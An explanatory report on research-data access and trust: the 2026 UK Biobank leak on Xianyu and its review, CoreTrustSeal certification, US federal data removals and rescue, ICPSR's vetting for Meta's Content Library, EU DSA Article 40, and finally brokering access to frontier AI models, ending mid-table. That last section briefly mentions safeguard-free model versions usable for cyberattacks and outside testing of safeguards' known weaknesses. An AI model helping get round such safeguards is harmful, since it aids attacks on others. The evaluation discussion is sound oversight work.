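
On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The charity was already paying a contractor to monitor the internet for its data, but neither the contractor nor the charity's own checks had detected the sale.

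Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either summary data that anyone could download for free or help with analysis, but three offered participants' records. The table gives the hospitals' explanations, which UK Biobank could not independently verify.

| Hospital linked to the listing | How the data got out | What UK Biobank saw |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate outside the project used a colleague's login | Screenshots from a seller who claimed to have records on all 500,000 volunteers |
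| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with China-Japan Union Hospital | No clear explanation | A screenshot from their project and a dataset from a different hospital's project |
| Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee outside the project used a registered researcher's login | An extract with some health outcomes |

UK Biobank notified the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, on 17 April and the government on 20 April. Alibaba removed the listings with support from the Chinese government. On 23 April the technology minister told the House of Commons that at least one of the datasets appeared to cover every volunteer (Murray, 2026). UK Biobank suspended its platform the same day at the government's request.

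Volunteers and the full board learned of the leak late. The board heard a week after the first warning. UK Biobank had agreed with the government not to tell volunteers before the minister spoke, so many learned of it from the news. UK Biobank did not finish sending about 425,000 emails and letters until 7 May. By 22 May, 158 people had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw, slightly fewer than after the earlier coverage of China.

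UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data through the three listings, and Murray told Parliament that the marketplace believed the same. The lack of a recorded sale is only modest reassurance, because Xianyu doesn't deliver data and a seller could arrange payment and delivery elsewhere. The charity's contractor also obtained participants' data linked to the Tongji listing, so at least one seller did hand over records.

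### How the data left a secure platform

Since August 2024, UK Biobank had required nearly all new projects to use its platform and had marked its data files as non-downloadable. But researchers still had to download their results, and the platform could not distinguish a table of results from an altered copy of the original records. Someone could modify a data file, label it as results and download it. UK Biobank believes this happened in all three cases, though it hasn't fully explained the second case.

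The charity prohibited this in its contract and warned researchers against it in training. The company running the platform also looked for unusual downloads, but only after they had happened.

UK Biobank said it followed the Five Safes, but it interpreted two of the tests loosely. For safe settings, it relied on a contract requiring researchers to keep the data secure rather than on a controlled room or computer system. For safe outputs, it reviewed researchers' publications, whereas ICPSR and the US Census Bureau check results before they leave the secure environment, when a mistake can still be corrected.

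UK Biobank knew about the gap and had been working on the specification for automated output checking since March 2025. It began procurement in February 2026. It had not introduced manual checks in the meantime because it estimated they would need more than 80 full-time staff. That estimate may well be right, since more than 20,000 researchers use the data. But UK Biobank could have limited downloads until it could check them, as it decided to do after the leak.

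### The review and the regulator

The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations, including that UK Biobank tell board members about incidents within 24 hours, set up a dedicated security team, review how it approves researchers, check everything that leaves the platform, and audit whether researchers have deleted old copies. The board accepted all nine.

The committee was not very independent. All five members sat on the charity's board or its committees. The secretary was the charity's general counsel, who had helped manage the response and was one of the executives the committee interviewed. The committee did appoint an outside risk expert, whose comments the report includes without naming the expert. It was still fairly blunt about the delays and apologized for the charity's slowness in policing researchers.

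A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the report balanced security and research well, and warned that treating every researcher as a risk would stifle science. medConfidential (2026) was much harsher, claiming that the detailed health data had "all leaked" and that the report failed to tell people this. Relations between the group and UK Biobank were already poor. According to medConfidential's *The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (2026), Collins invited the group to examine the charity's processes in 2023 and then withdrew his cooperation.

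UK Biobank can't show that the three listings were the only thefts. It had only begun to examine platform logs going back to mid-2024, which may be incomplete, and it can't inspect every downloaded copy. But the evidence in the review doesn't establish that everything leaked.

The ICO asked the charity for information and opened a separate enquiry into whether someone outside the charity had committed a crime. The review, published in June, records no findings from either.

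### A slow reopening

UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform to reopen in early May. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) instead announced a phased reopening from September and extended every project by six months. If the extension also covers projects that hold downloaded data, some may keep their copies past April 2027, by which time the charity had expected all such projects to end.

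The platform was still closed in mid-September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security firm had approved it, but that UK Biobank was waiting for permission from the government and the bodies that control national health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening".

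At first, researchers will be able to analyse data but not take any results away. UK Biobank will then check outputs manually, with limited capacity, and introduce an automated system in 2027. SC Media reports that users will also need two-factor authentication, and that the platform will log them out after 15 minutes of inactivity.

Access will also depend on what a researcher's colleagues have done. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* requires both the project and the institution to have completed their training, submitted their annual reports and deleted old data. This gives universities a strong reason to pursue researchers who have ignored reminders for years, but it is harsh on careful researchers whose colleagues won't reply.

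The closure stopped analyses partway through, and researchers told UK Biobank that they had missed or might miss thesis deadlines and that funded projects were falling behind. Researchers who had moved to the safer platform were the worst affected, because those who had kept downloaded copies under older contracts could presumably continue.

### What could vetting have prevented?

More thorough background checks would probably not have stopped the two thefts UK Biobank has an explanation for. The charity had approved the hospitals' projects, and the hospitals say the people who took the data had never applied for access. They used the logins of colleagues the charity had already vetted. Two-factor authentication makes this harder, but a researcher who shares her password may also share the code on her phone.

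Excluding Chinese institutions would have shut out the hospitals linked to the listings. But it would have gone against the equal terms volunteers had agreed to, and would not have stopped researchers elsewhere from uploading data by accident. UK Biobank might also have lost the anonymous researcher who alerted it.

Vetting is better suited to questions about purpose. A committee can decide whether an insurer's project serves the public, or refuse a project designed to rank races by intelligence. But once a researcher has a copy of the data, UK Biobank has to rely largely on her annual reports and on comparing her publications with the approved plan. It is unlikely to detect misuse this way if she uses the data for another purpose and publishes nothing.

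Registration also gives UK Biobank someone to hold responsible. Its analysts traced one listing to a project using coded participant numbers in a screenshot, and UK Biobank could then ban the hospitals involved. The ban may deter other institutions, but it doesn't retrieve data that someone has already copied.

Keeping the data on the platform and checking everything that leaves would have prevented much more. Researchers could not have uploaded files they didn't have, and a checker should have noticed a "result" with a row for each of thousands of people. UK Biobank never allowed researchers to download whole genome sequences, and the listings it traced contained tables of health data and protein measures, not whole genomes. This offers some support for the stricter approach, although genome files are so large that they would have been difficult to steal anyway.

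Output checking can't stop someone from photographing a screen. A supervised room like ICPSR's in Ann Arbor offers more protection, but would exclude most of UK Biobank's users, who work in more than 60 countries. A platform also has to support its users' research. When UK Biobank moved to platform access in 2024, researchers working with medical images objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, and the charity granted exemptions. About 200 institutions had exemptions when the committee reported.

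The new controls do little about copies that researchers already have. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted data from finished projects. Some may have deleted it but not returned a form. UK Biobank's contract lets it audit these institutions, but an auditor can't rule out copies kept elsewhere, such as on a former student's laptop.

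## What keeps an archive neutral and trusted?

Volunteers left UK Biobank both because their data leaked and because of who was using it, so an archive needs more than good security to keep people's trust. Depositors, researchers and the people whose data it holds also have to believe that it applies the same rules to every applicant and has no stake in what a study finds. An archive can be neutral in this sense and still affect politics, since a survey of hunger or crime usually helps one side of an argument.

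Archives try to earn trust through professional norms and outside certification. Since 2025, American archives have also had to decide what to do when their own government removes data.

### Professional norms

An archive treats applicants equally when it publishes its criteria and its staff apply them regardless of who is asking. ICPSR makes only limited checks on downloadable data, so its staff have little opportunity to show favouritism.

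Ensuring that staff have no stake in the findings is harder, because some of them are researchers too. ICPSR employees writing in Social Science Space (*What You Can Do as Data U.S. Taxpayers Paid For and Use*, 2025) describe themselves as researchers of economics and epidemiology. Staff like these understand what applicants need, but one of them might have to handle a rival's request. The obvious remedy is to pass that request to a colleague.

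Good documentation lets outsiders check both the data and the archive. According to Dale's *Archive Profile* (2005), written for a project on certifying digital archives, ICPSR required depositors to supply a codebook explaining every variable, along with the questionnaire or other instrument they had used. ICPSR kept one collection for users and a separate one that only its preservation staff could open. It alters some files to protect the people in them, so researchers need to know that someone can compare the released version with an earlier one.

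Staff learn these norms largely on the job and through professional associations such as IASSIST. Librarians often represent their universities at ICPSR, and their codes of ethics include not letting personal beliefs affect the access they provide. But nobody needs a licence to run a data archive, so an association can't stop someone who breaks its code from working, and enforcement is mostly up to employers.

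Employers can enforce confidentiality fairly well, because a leak often leaves evidence and staff have signed a pledge. Unequal treatment is much harder to prove, because an applicant who has waited three months doesn't usually know whether a better-connected colleague waited three weeks.

### A certificate from other archives

Certification gives outsiders a more definite basis for trusting an archive. CoreTrustSeal, a non-profit foundation registered in the Netherlands, certifies repositories that meet 16 requirements covering organization, data handling, and technology and security. The foundation revises the requirements every three years. The current edition took effect in January 2026, and Dolinar (2025), vice-chair of the foundation's board, described the proposed changes as minimal.

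An archive applying for CoreTrustSeal certification first writes a self-assessment that explains how it meets each requirement and links to evidence. Two reviewers from repositories that already hold the certificate then judge the answers in confidence. The board, which the reviewers elect, makes the final decision. The process can take up to two years, according to CoreTrustSeal's *Application and certification process*. CoreTrustSeal publishes successful applications but deletes any attachments, so readers can't always see the documents behind an archive's claims.

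CoreTrustSeal certification costs €3,000 and lasts three years. The process is closer to coaching than to an examination. Paying the fee doesn't guarantee success, but an applicant may revise its answers up to five times, according to CoreTrustSeal's *Administrative fee*.

By November 2025 the foundation had certified 263 repositories, but Dolinar reported that only 133 certificates were still valid. Some of the other repositories had probably closed or merged, and others may have been late to renew. The foundation's website listed 160 the next month, perhaps because it keeps a repository on the list for six months after its certificate expires. In Asia and the Pacific, Rouchon (2025), the board's chair, counted 18 active certificates and 13 expired. He also noted that the length of the reviews had come up in a conference session on repositories' experiences.

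The CoreTrustSeal foundation has few resources to speed up its reviews, because its reviewers are volunteers. It awarded 56 certificates in 2025 and spent just under €35,000, according to its *Financial Statement 2025* (2026). That sum probably wouldn't pay for one full-time archivist in much of western Europe. Reviewers may also know the people they are judging, since many of Europe's social science archives work together in CESSDA.

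The international standard ISO 16363 is far more demanding than CoreTrustSeal. An outside auditor checks a repository against more than 100 requirements. Dolinar, citing the 2012 edition, listed only two repositories with this certificate. The German standard DIN 31644 has 34 requirements, and five repositories held that certificate. A professional auditor is more independent than a fellow archivist but presumably costs much more than CoreTrustSeal's €3,000. An archive whose funders accept CoreTrustSeal has little reason to pay more.

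### How an archive shows that it can last

CoreTrustSeal requires an archive to have a plan to keep its data available, a requirement now called continuity of service. The applicant has to explain which services it is responsible for, how it would respond to a sudden change such as a disaster, and how it plans for the longer term. It should also name an organization that would take over the collection if the archive closed.

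Dolinar's training slides for reviewers include three sample answers about what would happen to an archive's collection if it closed. One applicant links to a written agreement under which a national repository would take its collection. Another writes only that closure is unlikely. The third has steady funding and is still trying to get an agreement with its parent organization. The last two have no written agreement with a successor, so reviewers can't rate them higher than "in progress" on this requirement.

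An archive can apparently still earn the certificate with that rating. Under CoreTrustSeal's *Best Practice for Reviewers* (2026), reviewers may ask it for a timetable, and they should expect an explanation if it has made no progress by the next renewal. A certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has agreed to take the data. The foundation is stricter about data that could identify people. According to Dolinar's slides, an archive holding such data can't rely on safeguards it has only planned.

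One practical reason to be lenient about continuity is that a small archive can't make a larger one sign an agreement. CoreTrustSeal (2026) acknowledges that the continuity requirement can be among the hardest for smaller and newer repositories to meet. In June 2026 its board endorsed the exit-planning template by Recker and colleagues, which gives these archives a starting point.

### What certification changes

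It is hard to tell whether certification changes how archives behave, because those that apply are likely to be well run already. ICPSR was one of the first six repositories to earn an earlier certificate, the Data Seal of Approval, in 2011, according to ICPSR's *CoreTrustSeal*. But Dale's profile shows that by 2005 ICPSR already had deposit agreements, rules on documentation, checks for identifying detail and off-site copies, so the certificate can hardly have caused them.

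Archives that start with fewer written policies may gain more from certification. Reviewers send back weak answers, and some applicants have presumably had to write policies they lacked. Measuring this effect properly would require comparing certified archives with similar ones that never applied.

CoreTrustSeal certification probably has little effect on researchers' trust, since they tend to choose an archive because it has the data they need. The UK Data Service describes the UK Data Archive's certificate as an assurance to users and funders, and funders seem the more likely audience. Some research networks also require the certificate. CESSDA does, and the European language research network CLARIN requires it for repositories that want the status of technical centre, according to Research Latvia's *CLARIN-LV successfully reacquires trusted repository status* (2026). An archive in such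 a network therefore has good reason to renew its certificate, even if its users have never heard of it.

A more serious limitation is that the certificate mainly covers preservation. Reviewers check that an archive can keep its data usable, has the necessary rights, follows the law and employs enough skilled people. None of the 16 requirements specifically covers whether similar applicants get the same answer or whether a depositor can block a study it expects to dislike. An archive that quietly favoured friendly researchers could probably renew its certificate as long as its files were safe and its documentation was complete.

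Security assessments don't measure whether an archive's staff treat applicants fairly either. In a 2024 assessment, ICPSR received the top rating in three areas and the second-highest in the other thirteen, which is good evidence that it takes care to prevent leaks.

An access broker can't get CoreTrustSeal's certificate, because only organizations directly responsible for preserving data are eligible. *Meeting community needs*, a CoreTrustSeal paper, reports that the foundation has consulted on whether the certificate could suit services without that responsibility. But its reviewers still first check that an applicant actively preserves what it holds.

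### The removal of federal data

After President Trump issued executive orders on gender and diversity programmes, US government agencies took down some 8,000 web pages within a few days of 31 January 2025. Many soon reappeared after a public outcry and some court orders, according to Social Science Space.

Removed datasets are harder to count than removed pages. Kellam (2026), who directs the volunteer-run Data Rescue Project, told a conference of data professionals in June 2026 that more than 90 agencies were believed to have removed about 3,000 datasets. Two months later, the project said an exact count was impossible.

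She described several kinds of losses. The Department of Homeland Security ended access to a collection of national infrastructure maps. The agriculture department ended its report on household food security, and the national survey of crime victims lost its questions on gender identity. An archive can copy a map before it goes offline, but it can't recover survey data that was never collected.

Data can be at risk even when no one has decided to hide it. In Ithaka S+R's interview *Preserving At-Risk Public Data*, the Data Rescue Project explained that some datasets were at risk because agencies' contracts with the companies storing or distributing them were ending. It had seen this particularly with climate data.

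### The growth of DataLumos

ICPSR has had a place to put threatened government data since 2016, when it launched DataLumos, according to Invest in Open Infrastructure's *DataLumos*. Anyone may deposit public data there. By June 2025, ICPSR's staff had downloaded more than 1,500 datasets that they thought the government might delete. Federal employees preparing for closures were also sending data to ICPSR.

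Volunteers with the Data Rescue Project had then uploaded another 826 datasets to DataLumos by September 2025 (Data Rescue Project, 2025). The total passed 2,500 by March 2026, according to slides by Kellam (2026), and 4,000 by July, according to the project's *Thank you Maggie Levenstein, outgoing ICPSR Director*.

Most of these files don't seem to get heavy use. In October 2025, DataLumos had just over 1,000 datasets from that year and around 9,000 downloads, or roughly nine per dataset, according to the Data Rescue Project's *Update for October 2025* (2025). But a rescued copy is partly insurance, so having few downloads doesn't make it worthless.

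Researchers need to know that a rescued copy is genuine. A volunteer may have missed a file or saved an outdated version, and once the agency's website is gone, nobody can check the copy against it. The Data Rescue Project therefore keeps a public tracker that records the responsible agency and the original web address, according to Columbia University Libraries' *Data Rescue* (2025). At Michigan, students have worked on improving the descriptions of rescued data, according to Harman and Kan's *ICPSR UROP Data Preservation Project*.

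This work also needs money, and federal sponsors are unlikely to provide much of it. ICPSR has been using the consortium's own funds, according to the Institute for Social Research's donation appeal, *Support critical government data preservation efforts*. Individuals responded with the record gifts that Levenstein reported to the Council. The MacArthur Foundation has supported the Data Rescue Project, and other donors, some anonymous, have paid for two posts there.

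Private donations make ICPSR a little less dependent on the agencies whose data it copies. But an archive can become beholden to its donors as well as its sponsors. Someone who donates because she is angry about the removals, for example, may expect ICPSR to oppose them too.

Volunteers can't recover the data lost to the self-censorship that Levenstein linked to federal funding. If a researcher drops a question about sexuality to protect her grant, the answers are never collected, so there is no deleted file for anyone to notice. The collection can become one-sided even if ICPSR's staff treat every deposit alike.

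ICPSR has tried to counter this. Two of its staff have worked to recover lost data on sexual orientation and gender identity, and its Council approved a revised mission statement that better reflects its commitment to inclusive access. A critic of diversity programmes might see the new wording as political, but ICPSR could answer that it has always wanted more people to be able to use its data.

### Six countries under a different rule

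The federal government has also limited whom American archives may serve. A rule new in 2025 restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to "countries of concern", which ICPSR's minutes from that June list as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. ICPSR was taking legal advice on how to comply, and Levenstein described access for researchers from these countries as a continuing challenge.

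The rule conflicts with equal treatment. A demographer in Beijing may have the same training, project and security measures as one in Boston and still be unable to get the data. ICPSR can't waive the law, but it can limit its refusals to those the law requires and tell applicants the reason.

Even that may be difficult, because a cautious lawyer will prefer a broad exclusion that is easy to apply, and a researcher in Havana whom ICPSR has wrongly turned away is in a poor position to complain. The public may also favour a broad exclusion, judging by the volunteers who left UK Biobank over China.

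### Does rescuing data mean taking a side?

ICPSR employees writing in Social Science Space see data rescue as stewardship. Preserving government data is part of ICPSR's long-standing work, and taxpayers have already paid for the federal data. Copying a dataset doesn't change its figures or commit anyone to a conclusion. Someone who thinks a programme was wasteful can use the rescued data as easily as someone who wants the programme restored. Librarians have rescued data under presidents of both parties, including the National Biological Information Infrastructure's website during the Obama administration.

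A sceptic could reply that people have to choose what to rescue and may choose what they care about. Harman and Kan's definition of at-risk data covers altered or deleted files, but also data "that may be considered politically sensitive". Staff time is limited, so a survey on gender identity may get attention before a dull file on grain shipments that is just as likely to disappear. Agencies can also have good reasons for withdrawing data, such as errors or privacy risks.

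Another difficulty is ICPSR's association with the Data Rescue Project, which does advocacy as well as copying files. In 2026 the project urged readers to oppose the closure of some National Archives facilities, responded to the White House budget office's proposed grant rules, and published a guest post accusing the Trump administration of wanting to whitewash history. It has thanked ICPSR as a partner in work to "back up and advocate for public data". Federal agencies sponsor many of ICPSR's archives, and an official who read all this might doubt that ICPSR was neutral.

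The case for stewardship still seems stronger for copying, provided that an archive chooses datasets by the risk of losing them and not by what they show. This rule will favour subjects that the current administration dislikes, but only because its agencies are removing data on those subjects. If a later administration hid figures on illegal border crossings, the same rule would protect them. Staff can fairly consider political sensitivity to predict what an agency will remove, but not to favour data that suits their own sympathies. ICPSR could make this easier to judge by publishing its reason for choosing each dataset.

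An archive that campaigns against a government's policies gives that government's supporters a reason to distrust it. ICPSR can accept the volunteers' files without adopting their positions, and it would probably be wise to make that separation visible. But it can't always stay out of politics. If an agency plans to stop releasing data on deaths in childbirth, an archive that objects is both defending the researchers it serves and criticizing government policy.

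## What happened when an archive vetted access to Meta's data?

From November 2023 to December 2025, ICPSR decided who could use the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts from Facebook, Instagram and later Threads. Meta owned the data and the software, so ICPSR acted as an access broker rather than an archive. Meta then moved applications to its own website and chose a French organization to review them. ICPSR still offers a secure environment for working with the library but now charges for it, while Meta offers one for free.

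### The original division of work

The Social Media Archive (SOMAR) is the part of ICPSR that collects research data from and about social media. When the library opened to researchers generally, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called the arrangement with ICPSR "a first-of-its-kind partnership" in *New Tools to Support Independent Research* (2023).

Researchers could search the library on a website or query it with their own code through an application programming interface (API). ICPSR vetted everyone who applied for either, according to the Institute for Social Research's *ICPSR to facilitate researcher access to Meta’s API Products* (2023). Meta then gave approved researchers access to the website. ICPSR gave them access to the API inside its secure environment, where its staff checked results before release.

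Meta decided what the library contained. For example, the library left out personal Instagram accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers until Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000. A researcher studying small-town politics could therefore pass ICPSR's review and still not find the accounts she needed. Meta also limited how much each user could search.

Researchers had to belong to an accredited non-profit university or another non-profit organization that mainly did research. Meta's *Get access*, as it appeared online in September 2025, estimated that review would take four to six weeks. A researcher who wanted the API then needed her university to sign a data use agreement with ICPSR, and she had to confirm her affiliation and project every year. She paid nothing, and Meta promised not to ask for her manuscript before publication if it relied only on the library.

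Neither Meta nor ICPSR seems to have published the number of applications, approvals or refusals, so outsiders can't tell how strict ICPSR was or whether Meta disagreed with any of its decisions. The best indication of scale is Meta's (2025) statement that it had gathered feedback from "hundreds of independent researchers".

ICPSR's role was useful to Meta, which cited the partnership in a letter to US senators as support for "a fair and independent application process". ICPSR's director told the Council that SOMAR was helping platforms comply with the EU's Digital Services Act, according to ICPSR's *April 11-12, 2024 Council Meeting Minutes* (2024).

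Some researchers interviewed for *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) described Meta's legal agreement as cumbersome, and one thought that getting access had taken "several weeks, maybe a few months". Researchers outside the United States also struggled with ethics requirements that reflected American practice. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) criticized the strict affiliation rule and called ICPSR's review an additional institutional layer. Meta suggested in its letter that people without a suitable affiliation use its business analytics tools or work with a third party.

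### Meta takes over the applications

The first change was to where researchers worked. In late summer 2025, SOMAR asked teams using the API whether they wanted to stay in its secure environment or move to one run by Meta. Lead researchers had until 15 September to choose Meta's environment, and SOMAR would then help transfer their files. Teams that didn't reply stayed with SOMAR. To move later, they had to apply to Meta and get SOMAR's approval for every result they took with them.

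SOMAR's *FAQ* told researchers at the time that applications and their review would not change. But on 8 December, Meta (2025) announced that researchers would submit applications through a portal hosted by Meta, and that the Secure Data Access Center (CASD), a French organization, would review them.

| | Before 8 December 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives applications | ICPSR | Meta |
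| Who reviews them | ICPSR | CASD, followed by processing at Meta |
| Usual wait | Four to six weeks | Two to three weeks at CASD, then two to three at Meta |
| How long approval lasts | Confirmed every year | Two years, with an extension of two more |
| Where researchers use the API | ICPSR's secure environment, with Meta's as an alternative from November 2025 | Either one |

The two stages of the new process still officially take four to six weeks in total, but they involve less paperwork. Researchers can accept Meta's terms online, and a separate agreement for their university is optional. SOMAR has also simplified its part of the process, and now asks each approved researcher to complete a form and a short training course.

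It is less clear how independent the decision is. CASD checks whether the applicant and project are eligible, and may ask for more information twice before the application fails. Meta's application guide describes the next stage as Meta "processing the application", but also calls it a "Meta review". The guide doesn't say whether Meta can refuse an applicant CASD has cleared.

Meta also now receives applications first. Researchers who want to investigate the company have to describe their projects on its portal, so Meta can presumably read their plans before CASD does. Previously, they applied to ICPSR, which told Meta when it had approved an application. There is no evidence that Meta has used this information against a researcher, but the possibility may discourage some critics from applying.

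### Why the arrangement changed

Meta has only partly explained the change. It said it built the portal in response to feedback, to make it easier to apply and get support. It praised CASD's standards and thanked SOMAR for its "expertise and dedication", but did not explain why a new portal required a new reviewer. SOMAR (2026) told readers only that applications had moved, and gave them Meta's address for questions.

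Meta may have wanted a European reviewer because of European law, or a cheaper or simpler process. ICPSR may also have been glad to give up the reviews, which took staff time and attached its name to a tool it didn't control. Nothing either side has published shows which explanation is right, so it would be unfair to assume that Meta removed ICPSR for being too independent.

Researchers' experience of the new process is not yet well documented. The published complaints about delays and legal agreements mostly concern the old process, and some researchers may well prefer a single portal.

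### Competing with a free service

SOMAR had planned to charge for its secure environment from January 2026 but postponed the fees until 1 March. Existing users pay $371 a month, and new ones also pay $1,000 to start. SOMAR's FAQ applied these fees to each research team, although its later notices refer only to "users". If the fees are per team, a new two-year project would cost $9,904, compared with nothing in Meta's environment.

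SOMAR says the fees cover computing, storage, security and staff, which it calls "significant ongoing costs". It doesn't say who paid those costs while access was free. The fees are unlikely to replace a large subsidy. Ten teams paying for a full year would bring in about $44,500, which might not cover one programmer's salary, and every team that leaves for Meta's free service reduces that income.

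Researchers who pay to use SOMAR's environment can export tables and summary statistics if SOMAR's staff, who review every export request, approve them. When SOMAR compared its environment with Meta's in 2025, Meta's automated system allowed researchers to export code and graphs but not tables or summary statistics, though Meta planned to add a review for them. SOMAR also gives each team one shared workspace.

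The rules on deletion also differ. Every 180 days, researchers using SOMAR's environment must remove posts that have disappeared from the library. Meta automatically clears results and local files from researchers' notebooks every month. Approved research on systemic risks in the EU is exempt from both rules, but anyone else who needs several months for an analysis may have to keep rerunning it.

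For some researchers, the main advantage is that ICPSR has no stake in what they find about Facebook. But a doctoral student without a grant may have to use Meta's free environment, even if she would rather not work on a system run by the company she is studying.

### The data that stayed at ICPSR

The change did not affect the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, because ICPSR holds those data itself. Researchers still apply to SOMAR for access and can use the data only in its secure environment.

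The election study's data is harder to access than the Content Library. SOMAR applies ICPSR's usual requirements for restricted data, including a terminal degree and a signed university agreement, and also asks for evidence that the lead researcher can handle sensitive data responsibly. The Content Library doesn't require a terminal degree, so master's students can apply. Holding the election data gives ICPSR more control over access but doesn't make access easier. The new fees also appear to apply to the election study, which has no free alternative.

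ICPSR also obtained the COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey after negotiating its transfer with Meta. ICPSR reported that researchers downloaded the restricted version 1,000 times between February and June 2025.

However, archived copies like these can't replace the Content Library, because the library offers posts in close to real time and the election study covers only one election. A researcher who wants to know how people are discussing this month's election needs Meta's cooperation or a law that compels it.

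Meta could easily replace ICPSR because no data had to move, and the same was true when the federal statistical agencies replaced it six months later. ICPSR did vet Meta's applicants for two years, so the case doesn't show that a broker is bound to lose its role. Income of its own would have helped SOMAR keep its environment free, but ICPSR still couldn't have admitted anyone to the library without Meta's consent.

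### A legal claim to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a claim to platform data that doesn't depend on the platform's goodwill. It applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, and covers research on "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to children. The Act provides two routes to the data, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The regulator is especially important here because most of these companies have their EU base in Ireland.

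For public data, researchers apply directly to the platform, which judges their applications. The law required Meta to give eligible researchers access, and Meta's library seems to be how the company meets this duty. The law did not require Meta to let ICPSR choose the researchers.

For data that the public can't see, a national regulator vets the researcher. She must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, and show that she needs the data for her project and can protect it. She can apply to the regulator in her country, which makes an initial assessment, but the regulator in the country where the platform is established decides. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The platform can ask for changes, and a dispute can go to mediation.

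### The first results

The route to non-public data opened in October 2025. On the first day, a team applied through the Dutch regulator for data from TikTok. Two members had already joined a pilot on how Article 40 should work. In February 2026, after about 80 working days, the Irish regulator rejected the application for failing five of seven conditions, including proof of vetted researcher status, independence from commercial interests and security, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026).

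This experience fits a prediction in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) that the first requests would be slow because researchers, regulators and platforms would have different expectations. The law firm Matheson reported in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request data. On 19 May, the European Commission and national regulators were still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests.

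The right to public data has produced clearer results, mostly against X, formerly Twitter. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. X had accepted only 4.7 per cent of their requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). The Commission treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay, according to *Digital Services Act*, from the German outlet Netzpolitik. The Commission also rejected attempts to restrict access by price, location or institutional affiliation. The decision binds only X, but the same reasoning could be used to challenge Meta's affiliation rule.

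Researchers can also sue for access. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, free use of its API until 30 June for research on the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case over German elections because it waited too long to sue, so a legal right is most useful to researchers who can find a lawyer quickly.

In July, the Commission accepted X's promises to process applications faster, provide its API for free and stop banning eligible researchers from using automated tools to collect public data. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, welcomed the promises but noted that X had not explained its new vetting process. A tracker of earlier applications to X had recorded no researcher receiving direct access.

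Even a platform that approves applications quickly can limit what researchers learn by choosing which data to provide. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) points out that platforms decide which accounts, formats and historical records to include under the public-data rule, and that nobody has systematically compared these data with what ordinary users see. ICPSR had the same problem with Meta's library, since it could vet applicants but could not tell whether the data were complete.

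## How does brokering an AI model differ from brokering a dataset?

A broker for frontier models would be in roughly the same position as ICPSR was with the Meta Content Library, choosing which researchers could use something that a company owned and could withdraw. But a model is harder to broker than a collection of posts. Every use takes computing time, a newer model may surpass it within weeks, and a researcher with deep access could do serious harm without revealing anyone's identity. Only a few companies make such models, and an unfavourable finding can damage them badly.

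### How researchers get access now

Most researchers can use frontier models as ordinary customers. A psychologist who wants to know whether a chatbot flatters people can open an account, pay for her queries and start the same day. No committee reviews her project. But she gets only the version on sale, with its safety filters on, and the developer can close her account. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) calls for laws to protect people who audit AI systems from suspensions and legal reprisals.

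Academics can also apply for credits (prepaid use of a model) or free accounts. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) covers ten public programmes as they stood on 19 September 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran four, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran two, a public agency ran one, and three went through universities or a consortium. The University of Toronto, for example, awards credits for Claude, so it already does a small part of a broker's job.

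Deeper access goes to organizations that negotiate for it, so the psychologist can't get it by filling in a form. These organizations include evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of frontier models, and government institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's voluntary agreements with two of the institutes, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have let both institutes test several versions of their safeguards and have given them details such as known weaknesses.

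### An award without permission to use it

Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, found only three hidden conditions across all ten academic programmes, though she had expected many. Nine programmes stated who could apply, but there were gaps in the information about later stages. Six didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about how people used it or what resulted. In eight or nine, the public terms didn't clearly show that a winner could begin her intended work without further action by her university.

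That last count includes programmes whose terms were merely unclear, and the two AI-assisted readings behind it often disagreed, so it doesn't show that eight or nine programmes have real barriers. But Lavinda encountered a barrier herself. She had won a 25-seat workspace for her research team, but her US university requires staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked whether she and her supervised students could use the workspace with public or other unrestricted research information. The system issued a ticket, but she had no answer after 18 days, and the university still hadn't replied when she published.

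Lavinda uses the term "authorization gap" for when a researcher has an award but isn't permitted to use it. One case isn't enough to tell how common this is, but a broker might avoid it by getting the university's signature first, as ICPSR does. This slows the researcher down at the start, but she isn't left holding an award while her university decides whether she may use it.

### From queries to the inside of a model

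Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into three levels. Each deeper level lets a researcher do more but also increases the risk.

| Depth | What the researcher can do | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | She uses a version that never refuses requests to prepare a cyberattack |
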